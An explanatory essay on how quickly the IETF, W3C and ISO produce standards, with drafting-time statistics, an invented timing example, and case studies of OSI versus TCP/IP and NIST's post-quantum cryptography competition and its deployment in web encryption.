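# How quickly standards bodies respond to new technologies, and what that implies for AI agents, training opt-outs and content provenance

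## How standards are made and how to time them

A technical standard is a written specification that lets products from different makers work together. A browser can open a page on another company's server because both makers followed the same published rules for requesting and sending pages. Other standards fix the size of a shipping container or the way to write a date. Following a standard is usually voluntary unless a statute or contract requires it, so most standards have an effect only when enough makers choose to follow them.

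Three organisations write most of the standards that matter for the internet. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes protocols, the rules by which computers exchange data. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) covers the formats and interfaces that browsers use. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) brings together national standards bodies and covers nearly everything else. All three usually start work after a technology is in use, and by the time they finish, makers may have settled on another method. Three efforts for artificial intelligence now run that risk: protocols for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user with little supervision), signals that let a website refuse to have its content used to train AI models, and records of content provenance, which show where an image or recording came from. Whether they are late depends on how standards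 are made and on the date one counts from.

### The IETF

The IETF has no formal membership and does not count votes. People take part as individuals, mostly on mailing lists, and the chairs of each group look for "rough consensus", which means that most participants agree and the group has dealt with the objections of those who do not.

Work begins with an Internet-Draft, a document that anyone may post and that has no standing. *The Internet Standards Process* (Bradner, 1996), the IETF's basic rulebook, bars vendors from claiming compliance with a draft, and a draft lapses after six months without a change. A company that announces it has "submitted" its format to the IETF may only have posted a draft, which commits nobody else to anything.

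To advance a draft, an author can present it at a DISPATCH session, where participants advise on where new work belongs. If a community is already interested, the IETF suggests requesting a "birds of a feather" session, or BoF, a meeting that tests whether to form a working group. It advises BoF organisers to start three to four months ahead and to favour drafts that explain the problem over drafts that propose a solution. The IETF meets three times a year, so a group that misses one meeting waits about four months for the next.

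If the BoF goes well, the Internet Engineering Steering Group, made up of the directors of the IETF's technical areas, approves a charter and a working group starts. The group revises its draft until no open issues remain. The chairs then issue a working group last call. This establishes consensus that the document is ready to move on, according to *An Unofficial Guide to Participating in the IETF* from the IETF's AIPREF Working Group, which works on AI preference signals. A "document shepherd", often one of the chairs, writes up the draft's history for the steering group, and an area director reviews it. A second last call is then open to the whole IETF. The IETF HTTP Working Group tells its authors to expect this call to last two weeks. The steering group makes the final decision, and the RFC Editor publishes the text as an RFC (Request for Comments).

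Some RFCs are only informational or experimental, not standards, and the standards track has two levels. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026) describes both in a draft that would replace the 1996 rulebook. The draft was in working group last call in July 2026, according to IETF's *Process Document Consolidation (procon)*. A Proposed Standard must be stable and well reviewed, but it usually doesn't need to have been implemented. To become an Internet Standard, it must spend at least six months as a Proposed Standard and have at least two independent, interoperating implementations in widespread use. Many protocols in daily use never advance beyond Proposed Standard, so the sensible date for an IETF standard is its first publication at that level.

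These rules require only four weeks of waiting. A working group's draft must be public for at least two weeks before the group recommends it, and the IETF-wide last call must last at least two more. Drafting normally takes years, and the rest of that time goes to argument, revision and testing. Appeals can add more, because an objector may go from the chairs to the area director, then to the steering group, then to the Internet Architecture Board, and the rules set no deadline for an answer. Salz and Bradner write that the process "deliberately forgoes deterministically swift execution of procedures" to leave room for real agreement.

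A late start is not simply a failure. Bradner described the procedures as aimed at "recognizing and adopting generally-accepted practices", which have to exist before anyone can recognise them. The official goals include timeliness as well as prior implementation and testing, and Bradner conceded that these goals conflict.

### The W3C

W3C's members, which are mostly organisations, approve new work. Its *Relation of Process Document to Patent Policy and Other Policies* (2023) describes three ways that work usually starts. People develop a proposal in a community group, members submit an idea, or W3C staff organise a workshop. Anyone can join a community group, but its reports are not standards. When there is enough interest, staff and members draft a charter, the members review it, and a working group starts.

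The group publishes a First Public Working Draft, then further drafts, then a Candidate Recommendation, which means the group thinks the design is finished and wants makers to build it. *Process 2025* (Daoust, 2025) marks both the first draft and the Candidate Recommendation as points where participants may exclude particular patents from the royalty-free licence they otherwise grant. The last step is the Recommendation, the W3C's name for a finished standard.

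W3C (2025) removed the "Proposed Recommendation" stage, effective 18 August 2025, and moved the members' review forward to the Candidate Recommendation. PPC Land's *W3C streamlines web standards process with major document updates* reported that working groups had complained the stage caused delay without adding meaningful review. The same revision added a charter refinement phase to settle small disputes before members vote on a charter. That probably moves some of the argument to before the official start, so drafting may look quicker without the whole process being any shorter.

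To publish a Recommendation, a W3C working group must show adequate implementation experience, wide review and a formal answer to every issue raised. The IETF usually requires no implementations for its first level of standard. A Recommendation is therefore more mature than a first-level IETF standard, and browsers often ship a feature years before it becomes part of one. Comparing the two bodies by their final dates makes the W3C look slower than it is, so comparisons involving web features should also give the Candidate Recommendation date.

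### ISO

At ISO, each country's national body has one vote, and those that commit to active work on a committee are its "P-members" (participating members). The current procedure comes from ISO/IEC (2026), a rulebook that ISO shares with the International Electrotechnical Commission. Rossi (2026), in *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*, told committees to apply it from 5 October 2026.

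A project starts as a new work item proposal. National bodies have 12 weeks to vote on it, or eight if the committee chair shortens the ballot. The proposal needs the support of two-thirds of the P-members voting, and four or five of them must also promise to provide experts. A working group then writes a working draft. Once the group agrees on the text, it becomes a committee draft, and national bodies have at least eight weeks to comment. The next stage is the Draft International Standard, which has a 12-week vote. It passes if two-thirds of the P-members' votes are in favor and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. If the text then needs technical changes, a final draft goes out for a six-week vote before publication.

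On the default path, voting and comment periods total 38 weeks, 26 of them after the project officially starts. A chair can shorten this by skipping the committee draft, and a Draft International Standard that passes without technical changes goes straight to publication.

Unlike the IETF, ISO has a deadline. Its central office cancels any project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 months for an International Standard. Committees must also check that each project is still relevant to the market. If a project will probably finish too late, "thus causing market players to adopt an alternative solution", they must cancel it or turn it into another kind of document.

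For years ISO also ran a "fast track" for texts already written elsewhere. Rossi's circular replaced both this and a similar route in the joint committee on information technology with a single adoption process. A committee first holds a four-week ballot on whether to consider the outside document, then puts it to the usual 12-week vote. An industry group approved as a "Recognized Submitter" in an eight-week ballot can propose its own documents for a renewable two-year term. If comments in the 12-week vote call for immediate technical changes, the adoption stops, though the text may go into the ordinary procedure if the submitter agreed to that in advance.

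The route is quick because the drafting happened elsewhere. ISO also takes the outside text more or less as it stands. Timing such a standard from ISO's own records would give a figure of months and leave out the years of work before it.

### Consortia

An industry consortium is a group of companies that writes a specification together and publishes it under its own name. The USB Implementers Forum, for example, maintains the specifications for USB plugs and cables. Members decide who may join, who votes and when the text is ready, and no outside body has to approve the result. A single company can also publish its own format without outside approval.

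Such a specification is a de facto standard if most makers follow it without a standards body's approval. Formal bodies have come to accommodate these standards. Under the rules set out by Salz and Bradner, the internet community may treat a widely used proprietary specification as if it were a standard. An IETF working group may also take one over as its starting point if the original developer hands control of future changes to the IETF, which companies do not always want to do.

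### Three measures of time

First deployment is the date a technology was first in public use. Response lag is the time from first deployment to the start of formal work in a standards body. Drafting time runs from the start of formal work to publication, and total lag is their sum. Formal work starts when a body charters a working group, when an existing group adopts a draft, or when ISO members accept a project. A BoF or a community group does not count, because either may not lead to formal work.

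This example is invented. In March 2012 a start-up sells the first few hundred doorbells that ring a phone. In March 2015 a large manufacturer starts selling its own version in shops nationwide. In November 2016 a rival launches, and customers find that its doorbells don't work with the large manufacturer's app. The IETF charters a working group in March 2019 and publishes a Proposed Standard in March 2022. The main manufacturers build the standard into their products in September 2023.

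| Start date chosen | Response lag | Drafting time | Total lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012, first sale | 7 years | 3 years | 10 years |
| March 2015, mass sale | 4 years | 3 years | 7 years |
| November 2016, first incompatibility | 2 years 4 months | 3 years | 5 years 4 months |

The events are the same in every row, yet the total lag falls by almost half. Drafting time stays the same because the body's own records fix its start and end. Only the response lag is uncertain, and people tend to choose a start date that suits their argument: a critic of standards bodies will start from the first prototype, and a defender from the day the problem became obvious. The definition of first deployment gives March 2012. Few real technologies have such a clear beginning, so each case needs a stated start date, along with any other date that an informed person could defend and that would noticeably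 change the result.

Publication and adoption also need separate dates, because a standard counts as adopted only once the main makers follow it. The doorbell standard was published in March 2022 and adopted 18 months later. Some standards are never adopted. The response lag can be negative if a committee starts work before the technology is in use. For a standard still being drafted, the time elapsed so far is a minimum for the total.

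### When a practice is entrenched

A long lag does harm only if a practice becomes entrenched in the meantime. A practice is entrenched when it is so deeply built into products, contracts and habits that makers would ignore a standard requiring change, or could follow it only at great cost. Three tests help show whether a practice is entrenched.

1. Most traffic or most users rely on one method. Measurements of network traffic or market share can settle this, with some care about who did the measuring.
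2. Major products or revenues depend on the method. Company accounts, regulatory filings and product documentation are the places to look.
3. The method's main users have refused to change. The evidence is a public refusal, or years of inaction after a standard came out.

Suppose that in 2019 four-fifths of the doorbells used the large manufacturer's private format, and that the manufacturer sold a subscription that worked only with that format. The format would pass the first two tests but fail the third, because the manufacturer switched in 2023, so it was dominant but not entrenched. A practice that passes all three tests is clearly entrenched. If it passes only one or two, the verdict is a matter of judgement, and the third test counts most because it is based on what people did when asked to change. But that test can be applied only after someone has asked, and by the time anyone has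 refused, the best moment for a standard has usually passed.

The technology policy researcher David Collingridge described the general form of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life it is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. Once the effects are plain, the technology has become part of the economy and change is slow and expensive. A standards body that responds quickly therefore has to guess, while one that responds slowly writes rules for people who no longer need them. There may be a usable period between these extremes. Collingridge advised favouring technologies and decisions that are easy to correct later, which for a standard would mean publishing something small and revisable early.

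*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economist Paul David's essay on the typewriter keyboard, explains how a standard becomes hard to change. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. David named three conditions: the parts of the system had to match (here the machine and the typist's training), each new user made the same choice cheaper for the next, and the investment in skill was hard to undo. Under those conditions, early and partly accidental events can decide the outcome, which economists call path dependence. David argued that the result was an inferior keyboard, citing wartime US Navy experiments in which the rival Dvorak layout repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

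Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis attacked that evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found the Navy study badly designed and pointed out that August Dvorak, who held the patent on the layout, was a Navy specialist in such studies at the time. A 1956 test for the US General Services Administration found no case for retraining typists. They also argued more broadly that if a much better method exists, somebody can usually make money by moving people to it, so a method that survives is probably not much worse than its rivals.

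Their case about keyboards looks stronger than David's. It does less to undermine path dependence, since a layout can owe its position to an early accident and still be good. An entrenched practice is therefore not necessarily a bad one, and a standards body that arrives late may have nothing to fix. But the argument holds only when the people who would gain from a switch can pay for it, or can pay someone to arrange it. An employer who retrains typists, for example, benefits from their faster typing. When a practice mainly harms people who had no part in choosing it, there may be nobody who would profit from changing it, and a worse method can last a long time.

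## What publication records show about drafting time

Standards bodies date their documents, so drafting time is much easier to measure than response lag. The IETF keeps the fullest public record. Its database, the Datatracker, lists the versions of each Internet-Draft with their submission dates, and researchers have used it to measure the drafting time of thousands of documents.

### How long the IETF takes

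The largest count is in *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin, Karan and colleagues, 2021), which measured the days from first draft to publication for 5,707 RFCs published between 2001 and 2020, including informational and experimental ones. The median rose from 469 days in 2001 (about 15 months) to 1,170 days in 2020 (a little over three years).

Drafting times calculated from publication records start with the first posted version, which is usually an individual's own draft that no working group has adopted. Formal work starts only at adoption, so these times include some response lag as well as drafting. Separating the two requires the history of each document. *Evaluation of a Sample of RFCs Produced in 2018* (Huitema, 2021) traced those histories for 20 RFCs picked at random from about 200. Three of them came through the Independent Stream, a route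 by which an editor publishes documents outside the working groups. The other 17 took 1,200 days on average.

| Stage (17 RFCs, in days) | Average | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft to IETF-wide last call | 999 | 76 | 1,766 |
| IETF-wide last call and steering group review | 110 | 16 | 313 |
| Editing and publication | 104 | 51 | 161 |
| Whole process | 1,200 | 327 | 1,871 |

These drafts waited about 250 days on average for a working group to adopt them. Excluding that wait, drafting took roughly 950 days, or two years and seven months.

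Argument and revision inside the working group take up most of the time, so faster reviewers or editors would save little. The authors' final check averaged 39 days, although its name, AUTH48, suggests 48 hours. Abolishing it would shorten a three-year process by only about a month.

Drafting times varied widely. In the full sample of 20 documents, the fastest quarter took 715 days (about two years) or less, and the slowest quarter took at least 1,537 (a little over four years). An eight-page specification for carrying WebSockets (two-way connections between a browser and a server) over a newer version of HTTP took 327 days, while a 33-page extension to a routing protocol took 1,871. Length explains little of this variation, since two specifications of about 160 pages took 771 and 1,576 days. The eight documents on the standards track had a median of 1,402 days, about six months longer than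 the median for the whole sample, which is consistent with people arguing longer over a text that will bind them. But eight documents are too few to prove it, and Huitema warned that even 20 are too few for general statistics.

Geoff Huston, chief scientist at APNIC, the Asia-Pacific registry for internet addresses, has a newer and much higher estimate. He told an IETF research group in 2024 that an RFC now takes six to eight years, and wrote in *Making an RFC in Today's IETF* (2024) that the process takes about four times as long as it did 20 years earlier. The other studies also found that the process has slowed, but they found shorter times. Only one of Huitema's 20 documents took more than six years, and its path was unusual. It was a security proposal that failed to win consensus in its working group and was later published through the Independent Stream. Three to four years is the better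 estimate.

### Why it became slower

Huitema also drew samples from 1998 and 2008. The median was 365 days in 1998, 1,081 in 2008 and 1,221 in 2018, so most of the slowdown came before 2008. One possible cause is a shortage of readers. The IETF had about eight meeting attendees for each RFC it published in 1998, and about five in 2018. But it had fewer than four in 2008, and the median was still a little higher in 2018, so attendance can't be the whole explanation.

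McQuistin and colleagues looked for causes in the documents. RFCs did not get longer over the period, but they cited and amended more earlier RFCs, and until about 2010 the number of binding requirements per page rose. None of these changes correlated strongly with the time a document took. The number of revisions did, though counting revisions is close to measuring the delay itself. The researchers' best guess is that RFC authors now deal with more people. In 2000, 5.5% of authors exchanged email with more than 25 others during the year, and by 2015 almost a quarter did.

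The economist Timothy Simcoe linked the earlier part of the slowdown, from 1993 to 2003, to conflict over who would profit as the internet became commercial (*Standard Setting Committees*, 2012). In the manuscript version, Simcoe (2010) analysed 2,601 of the 3,521 drafts that IETF working groups received in those years, leaving out those that were never revised.

Simcoe measured commercial conflict with a "suit-to-beard" ratio, the share of email domains on the working group's mailing list that ended in .com or .net during the year before each draft arrived. Because companies may be drawn to harder problems, which could also cause delay, Simcoe compared standards with informational and experimental RFCs. These pass through the same committees and reviews, but the IETF does not endorse them, so nobody gains much by blocking one. If standards slow down more than these documents do as companies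 join a group, the extra delay probably comes from the commercial stakes.

Each additional percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to a standard's development. Participation rose by about 30 points during the 1990s, adding roughly eight months, a large share of the 774 days that the average Proposed Standard took. Simcoe measured from a draft's submission to a working group until its last revision, which excludes final editing. The effect was stronger for protocols close to the applications people use, where technology was changing fastest, and protocols for AI agents are in that category.

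The method has two weak points. Authors can move a contested draft off the standards track to get it through, which would distort the comparison. To deal with this, Simcoe counted words such as "must" and "shall" in the first version, because they signal what kind of document the authors originally intended. That works only if drafts full of such words aren't slower for some other reason, such as a wider scope. The method also depends on nobody fighting over informational documents. If people do, the true effect is larger than the estimate, which would not undermine the conclusion.

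Commercial participation is a less convincing explanation for the increase after 2001, when the median in McQuistin's data more than doubled. Companies already supplied over 80% of participants by then, so their share had little room to grow. Perhaps each company had more at stake, since Simcoe found that the effect of commercial participation strengthened over time. The larger number of people each author has to satisfy may matter more.

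Some of this delay is useful. In Simcoe's economic model, a committee may do well to wait because someone may propose a better design. It waits too long when the winner would gain privately and has no easy way to compensate the losers, for example with a technical compromise or a generous patent licence.

### ISO and the W3C

Most of the figures for ISO are targets. Course notes from Standards Norway, the Norwegian member body, allow up to 36 months for the default path, including 24 to reach the Draft International Standard. The shortest path takes nine months. ISO counts the time from when members approve the new project.

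Standards that ISO published in 2002 had taken 3.6 years on average, longer than today's default limit. That was faster than in earlier years, partly because projects began with more mature documents, so more of the writing took place before the measured period began. ISO had also cancelled some projects for overrunning and then readmitted them at a later stage. Around that time it introduced separate tracks, including an accelerated one of 24 months and a default one of 36. *Enterprise Engagement and ISO Standards eBook*, from the trade group Enterprise Engagement Alliance, gives a more recent average of three years, but that figure is second-hand and suspiciously close to the default limit.

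ISO cancels projects that run far over its deadline, so very long durations rarely appear among its published standards. An average of about three years could mean that ISO finishes its projects on time, or that cancellations remove the slowest ones from the count.

Two well-known W3C specifications give an idea of the range of drafting times, though they are not a representative sample. WebAuthn, which lets people log in to websites without a password, went from first working draft in May 2016 to Recommendation in March 2019, a little under three years. WebRTC, which carries video calls between browsers, took more than nine years, from October 2011 to January 2021. *Analysing Internet Standards Data* (Perkins, Castro and colleagues, 2026) points out that the W3C offers data about its documents through a public interface, so a proper count is feasible.

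They also warn against comparing standards bodies too directly, since each follows its own process and timescale. The Datatracker's older records are incomplete, which makes the early IETF figures less reliable than the recent ones. Outsiders can't measure drafting time at some bodies, such as the International Telecommunication Union's standards arm and 3GPP, the group behind mobile phone standards, because these bodies generally show their working documents only to members.

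### What the figures leave out

None of these measures includes the years when a technology was in use but nobody had proposed a standard. In the invented doorbell example, a study of publication records would have found about three years, not the ten that had passed since the first sale.

Publication records also leave out abandoned work. Huston counted 39,719 Internet-Drafts posted since June 1989 and 8,225 RFCs published by the IETF and its related bodies, a success rate of about 21%. That rate understates the success of serious proposals, since anyone can post a draft and many never reach a working group. Simcoe's data are a better guide because they cover only working group drafts. About 40% of the sample had expired or was still unfinished when Simcoe stopped tracking it in June 2008. Of another 920 drafts that nobody ever revised, only 79 became RFCs.

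An invented example shows how much this matters. Ten projects all start in January 2016.

| Project | Outcome | Time from start |
|---|---|---|
| A | Published | 1.5 years |
| B | Published | 2 years |
| C | Published | 2.5 years |
| D | Published | 3 years |
| E | Published | 3.5 years |
| F | Published | 4.5 years |
| G | Published | 6 years |
| H | Abandoned | 1 year |
| I | Abandoned | 3 years |
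| J | Abandoned | 5 years |

A researcher who collects the published standards in 2023 finds seven, with a median drafting time of three years. That median leaves out the three abandoned projects, whose users still have no standard, and nobody could tell in 2016 which projects would fail. Five of the ten projects had produced a standard after 3.5 years and the sixth did so after 4.5, so the median wait is about four years if the abandoned projects count as never finishing.

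The date of the count also affects the median. If the researcher counts in January 2020, only projects A to E are published, and F and G are still in progress. The median is then 2.5 years, because the slow projects haven't been published yet.

The same arithmetic gives a rough correction for the IETF. If 40% of drafts never finish, half of all drafts will have become RFCs only when five-sixths of the successful ones have. In Huitema's sample of 17, that takes more than four years, compared with a median of about three years and four months. This correction is probably a little too large, because the text of an expired draft may have been merged into another draft that meets the same need. But the record can also understate the delay, because when one group gives up and a new one starts again, the second attempt is timed from its own start.

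Standard statistical methods for unfinished cases would be too optimistic about drafting times here, because they treat a project that drops out as if it would have gone on like the rest. *Learning When to Quit* (Tarantino, Simcoe and Ganglmair, 2018) uses IETF data on successful and abandoned projects to model the decision to stop. In the model, authors learn over time whether others will accept an idea, and they quit as they grow more pessimistic. The abandoned projects would therefore probably have taken longest, if they had finished at all.

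The average draft in the IETF's repository was 825 days old in February 2024, or about two years and three months, according to Huston. This is the drafts' age so far, not the time they took to complete. A few authors have kept drafts alive for well over a decade by reissuing them, and the oldest in 2024 had been going for 22 years and eight months. Approved texts can also stall. The RFC Editor's *Publication Queue* for December 2025 included a draft on cable networks that had been there since May 2022, and it would not count in any median until it was published.

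Huitema grouped documents by year of publication, as did McQuistin and colleagues. This makes delays look shorter when a standards body is growing quickly, because most of its projects are recent and those already finished are mostly the quick ones. The IETF grew fast in the 1990s, so the 365-day median for 1998 may be too low and the later slowdown may look steeper than it was. Simcoe avoided this problem by grouping drafts by the year they were submitted, and still found that delays grew by 49 days a year for standards and 31 for other documents.

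## Standards written ahead of the technology: OSI networking and post-quantum cryptography

Standards bodies sometimes start work before a technology is in wide use. In 1977, ISO set out to write a complete set of rules for connecting computers of different makes, called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). In 2016, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets cryptographic standards for the US government, asked cryptographers for methods that would withstand quantum computers. Governments backed both efforts, and each took between seven and eight years to publish its first main results. OSI lost to TCP/IP, the protocols the internet runs on. NIST's algorithms now protect most of the traffic people send to Cloudflare, one of the largest networks on the web.

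### OSI against TCP/IP

ISO was early for the market, though others had already built the underlying technology. Packet switching breaks a message into blocks that travel separately, and the receiving computer puts them back together. The ARPANET, a network funded by the US Defense Department's research agency, had used it since 1969, and IBM launched a networking scheme for its own machines in 1974. There was no agreed way to connect different makers' computers, and few customers yet wanted one. The historian Andrew Russell, in IEEE Spectrum's *OSI* (2013), puts US revenue from computer communications at $46 million in 1970 and $4.9 billion in 1988.

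Some of the internet's designers first sought a formal standard. An international group chaired by Vint Cerf agreed on a protocol in 1975 and submitted it to the CCITT, the standards body for telephone networks, which rejected it as too risky and untested. The group wanted datagrams, packets routed independently with no connection set up beforehand, while the telephone engineers wanted virtual circuits, which fix a path first, as a phone call does. Cerf gave up the chair and joined Bob Kahn at ARPA, where they directed a small group of contractors in developing the design the two had published in 1974 into TCP/IP.

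ISO began work on OSI in 1977 at the request of the British computer industry, with French and American support. The aim was partly commercial, since a common standard would help smaller makers compete with IBM and the telephone monopolies. The committee's chairman, Charles Bachman, started with a reference model that divided the work into seven layers, from the cable up to applications such as email, so that separate committees could write the protocols for each layer. ISO published the model in 1984. (A timeline beside Russell's article gives May 1983, but the standard's number, ISO 7498:1984, supports the later date.) The model only described the jobs that protocols would have to do, so there was nothing to install until the protocols themselves came later in the decade.

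By then people were using TCP/IP every day. ARPA had paid researchers to build it into popular operating systems, including the version of Unix developed at the University of California, Berkeley. On 1 January 1983 ARPA stopped supporting the ARPANET's older protocol, and contractors had to switch to TCP/IP or lose their connection.

Governments backed OSI anyway. In 1985 the US National Research Council advised the Defense Department to move gradually from TCP/IP to OSI, and the department accepted the advice. In 1988 the Commerce Department issued the Government OSI Profile (GOSIP), a list of OSI protocols that federal agencies had to require in the computers they bought after August 1990. The European Economic Community, IBM, Honeywell and Digital Equipment also supported OSI. But GOSIP governed only purchases, so an agency could buy a machine with OSI support and run TCP/IP on it, and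 many did. In 1995 the government revised the profile and dropped the requirement.

Russell mainly blames the openness of OSI's committees. Any interested party could take part, and delegates argued even over the difference between "will comply" and "should comply". They never settled whether to use datagrams or virtual circuits, so they put both into the standard. This made it larger and meant that two products could each follow OSI and still fail to connect. But the IETF is at least as open, so openness can't be the whole explanation. The timing of that openness probably mattered more. A small group had fixed the core of TCP/IP before the IETF first met in 1986, so later participants argued over additions to something that worked, while OSI's delegates began arguing when everything could still change.

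IBM had reasons to slow OSI down, because it already sold its own network design. John Day, a member of the US delegation, recalled that IBM's representatives played the quarrelling delegates "like a violin". This helps to explain why OSI was late, but not why customers chose TCP/IP, which IBM did not control either.

Price explains more of that choice. Companies had to buy paper copies of the OSI standards from ISO, one at a time, and then write or buy the software, while anyone could get TCP/IP for free. An engineer at IBM France told Russell that OSI was more complete and elaborate but expensive, and that customers could simply load TCP/IP. US government money made free distribution possible and also shielded Cerf and Kahn from the commercial politics that surrounded OSI. European governments put money and political weight behind OSI without getting the same result, whereas ARPA's money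 had paid for programs that people could install.

Noel Chiappa (2013), an engineer who lived through these events, replied on an internet history mailing list that Russell's article was accurate but too focused on the standards process. He stressed TCP/IP's head start. A network is more useful the more people it reaches, so each new user had a reason to join the one that already had users. This is the best explanation of why the mandates failed, since an agency that switched to OSI would have found few others to talk to. It also suggests that a quicker committee would not have saved OSI. Had ISO published the model three years earlier, the protocols and products would probably still have arrived after the ARPANET switched to TCP/IP in January 1983.

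OSI's supporters noticed. In 1989 one of them, Brian Carpenter, gave a talk entitled "Is OSI Too Late?" and received a standing ovation.

By 1992 TCP/IP was so entrenched that even its own leaders failed to replace part of it. The internet was outgrowing its addressing scheme, and the Internet Activities Board, then its senior technical committee, proposed switching to an OSI protocol called CLNP. Engineers revolted at a meeting that July and afterwards removed the leaders responsible. Russell attributes this to prejudice against OSI. Dave Crocker (2013), who sat on the IETF's steering group at the time, calls that a gross mischaracterisation. He says CLNP had a reasonable chance of winning, and people were angry that the board had chosen it before the community finished comparing the candidates. The internet engineers designed their own replacement, IPv6, in 1996, but users were slow to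 leave the old addresses, and in 2013 IPv6 carried only about 1% of internet traffic.

One product of the OSI era that did spread is X.509, a digital certificate format that came out of the work on electronic directories. Websites still use it to prove their identity to browsers, and engineers are finding it the hardest part of web security to protect against quantum computers.

### NIST's competition

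Public-key cryptography lets a browser and a web server that have had no earlier contact agree on a secret key, and lets the server prove its identity with a digital signature. The usual methods, RSA and elliptic curves, rely on mathematical problems that were thought to take ordinary computers too long to solve. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve them. Nobody has built one large enough, but an attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later, so data that must stay secret for 20 years needs protection 20 years before such a computer exists. NIST therefore had a specific threat to address and a reason to start early that cryptographers broadly accepted.

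NIST called for post-quantum algorithms in December 2016 and closed submissions in November 2017. Each team had to submit a full specification with working code, and NIST published the submissions so that rivals and outsiders could attack them.

| Date | Stage | Candidates or result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | First round | 69 complete submissions |
| January 2019 | Second round | 26 candidates |
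| July 2020 | Third round | 7 finalists and 8 alternates |
| July 2022 | First selection | 4 algorithms chosen, 4 others kept for more study |
| August 2024 | Publication | 3 standards: ML-KEM, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA |
| March 2025 | Second selection | HQC chosen as a backup to ML-KEM |

ML-KEM, which entered the competition as Kyber, is for agreeing on keys, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are for signatures. The process took seven years and eight months from call to publication, slightly longer than ISO took for the OSI reference model.

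Much of that time went into breaking candidates. In February 2022 the cryptographer Ward Beullens published *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, which showed how to recover a secret key for the smallest version of Rainbow, one of three signature finalists, in about 53 hours. That July NIST kept SIKE, a method for agreeing on keys, for further study. Less than four weeks later Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. Neither attack needed a quantum computer. If NIST had standardized its 2020 finalists, it would have published a signature scheme that a laptop could break.

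Attacks are still eliminating candidate schemes. NIST opened a separate call for more signature schemes in 2022, and HAWK was one of the entrants. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the AI company's model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK. The work took the model about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. No production system used HAWK, so the attack harmed no users.

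The competition also gave losing teams less power than OSI's committees did, because NIST made the decision itself. A team could not negotiate its preferred features into a rival's design, as the telephone engineers had done with virtual circuits. But NIST succeeded partly because its job was smaller. It needed to replace two components of systems that already worked, whereas ISO was trying to design the whole system. An open competition to design a complete network would have faced many of the same disputes as OSI.

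ML-KEM and ML-DSA both rest on problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, so one mathematical advance could damage both. More rounds in the process would not have removed this weakness. Anthropic published new results on lattice problems in late 2026. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) explained that the attacks would need quantum computers that don't exist and running times longer than the life of the galaxy. NIST had also prepared for the risk to lattices by selecting SLH-DSA and HQC, which depend on different mathematics.

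### Encryption switched first

Google began testing post-quantum key exchange before NIST had finished its standards, first in a test version of its Chrome browser in 2016 and then in larger trials with Cloudflare in 2019. The trials used a hybrid, in which the browser and the server carry out two exchanges at once, one with an established elliptic-curve method and one with a new algorithm. They combine the two secrets into a single key, so an attacker has to break both exchanges. One of the 2019 trials used SIKE, and anyone who recorded that traffic and later applied Castryck and Decru's attack on SIKE would still have had to break the elliptic-curve exchange.

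In 2022, Cloudflare turned on hybrid encryption for all the websites it serves, according to *Cloudflare targets 2029 for full post-quantum security* (2026). Chrome made it the default on desktop computers in April 2024, four months before NIST published its final standard. The new keys made the browser's opening message too long for a single packet, and some servers that had always received one packet failed. NIST's final ML-KEM also differed from the draft, so Chrome had to switch versions that November. Because browsers update themselves and the two ends of a connection negotiate which method to use, a company could adopt an unfinished algorithm and replace it later fairly easily.

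The IETF finished last, though its working group for TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, had adopted a draft on hybrid key exchange in April 2020. Meanwhile, Chrome and Cloudflare could connect because both followed a short Internet-Draft by a Cloudflare engineer and a university cryptographer. Kernel-Error's *Post-Quantum-TLS wird ernst* (2026), from a German technical blog, reports that RFC 10024 now standardises hybrid key exchange with ML-KEM. The IETF therefore took about six years, and published its text about four years after Cloudflare turned on hybrid key exchange by default. The delay did little harm, because NIST had already chosen the algorithm and the companies needed only a common way of packing it into a message.

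About half of the traffic to Cloudflare used post-quantum encryption in October 2025, according to Cloudflare's *Keeping the Internet fast and secure* (2025). The share was over 65% of human traffic by April 2026 and 73% of human connections by December, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026). These figures cover one company's network, and only the connections between visitors and Cloudflare. Cloudflare's separate connections to site owners' servers may use older methods.

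An independent count of websites gives a lower figure. Wickramasinghe, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, made more than two billion test connections to a million domains from 11 locations between July 2025 and March 2026. According to UNSW's companion site for the study, they could follow 684,494 domains throughout. Nearly half of these defaulted to post-quantum key exchange by March 2026, almost all with the same hybrid. Companies that run websites for others, such as Cloudflare, made most of the switch. Government sites and sites run by their owners mostly kept the old methods. The researchers found little connection between a country's official timetable and what its servers did. GOSIP had failed in a similar way, with agencies ordering one thing and running another. This time a few suppliers could make the change for millions of customers, who did not have to do anything.

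### Authentication is slower

The 73% of connections that use post-quantum encryption still rely on older certificates to prove which site the visitor has reached. One reason is that replacing them did not seem urgent. Recording traffic now does not help an attacker forge signatures later, so while quantum computers looked distant, Cloudflare saw no value in new certificates, "only effort".

The size of post-quantum signatures is the harder problem. An elliptic-curve signature takes 64 bytes, and one made with the smallest version of ML-DSA takes 2,420. Setting up an ordinary web connection usually involves five signatures and two public keys, which take about 14,700 bytes with ML-DSA, up from around 450. A server can normally send about ten packets, or 14,600 bytes, before it has to wait for a reply, so the signatures and keys alone would use up that limit. Cao (2026), in *Network Impact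 of Post-Quantum Certificate Chain sizes on Time to First Byte*, found that delay rises in steps as certificates pass such limits, and that post-quantum methods make the opening exchange from five to more than 20 times larger.

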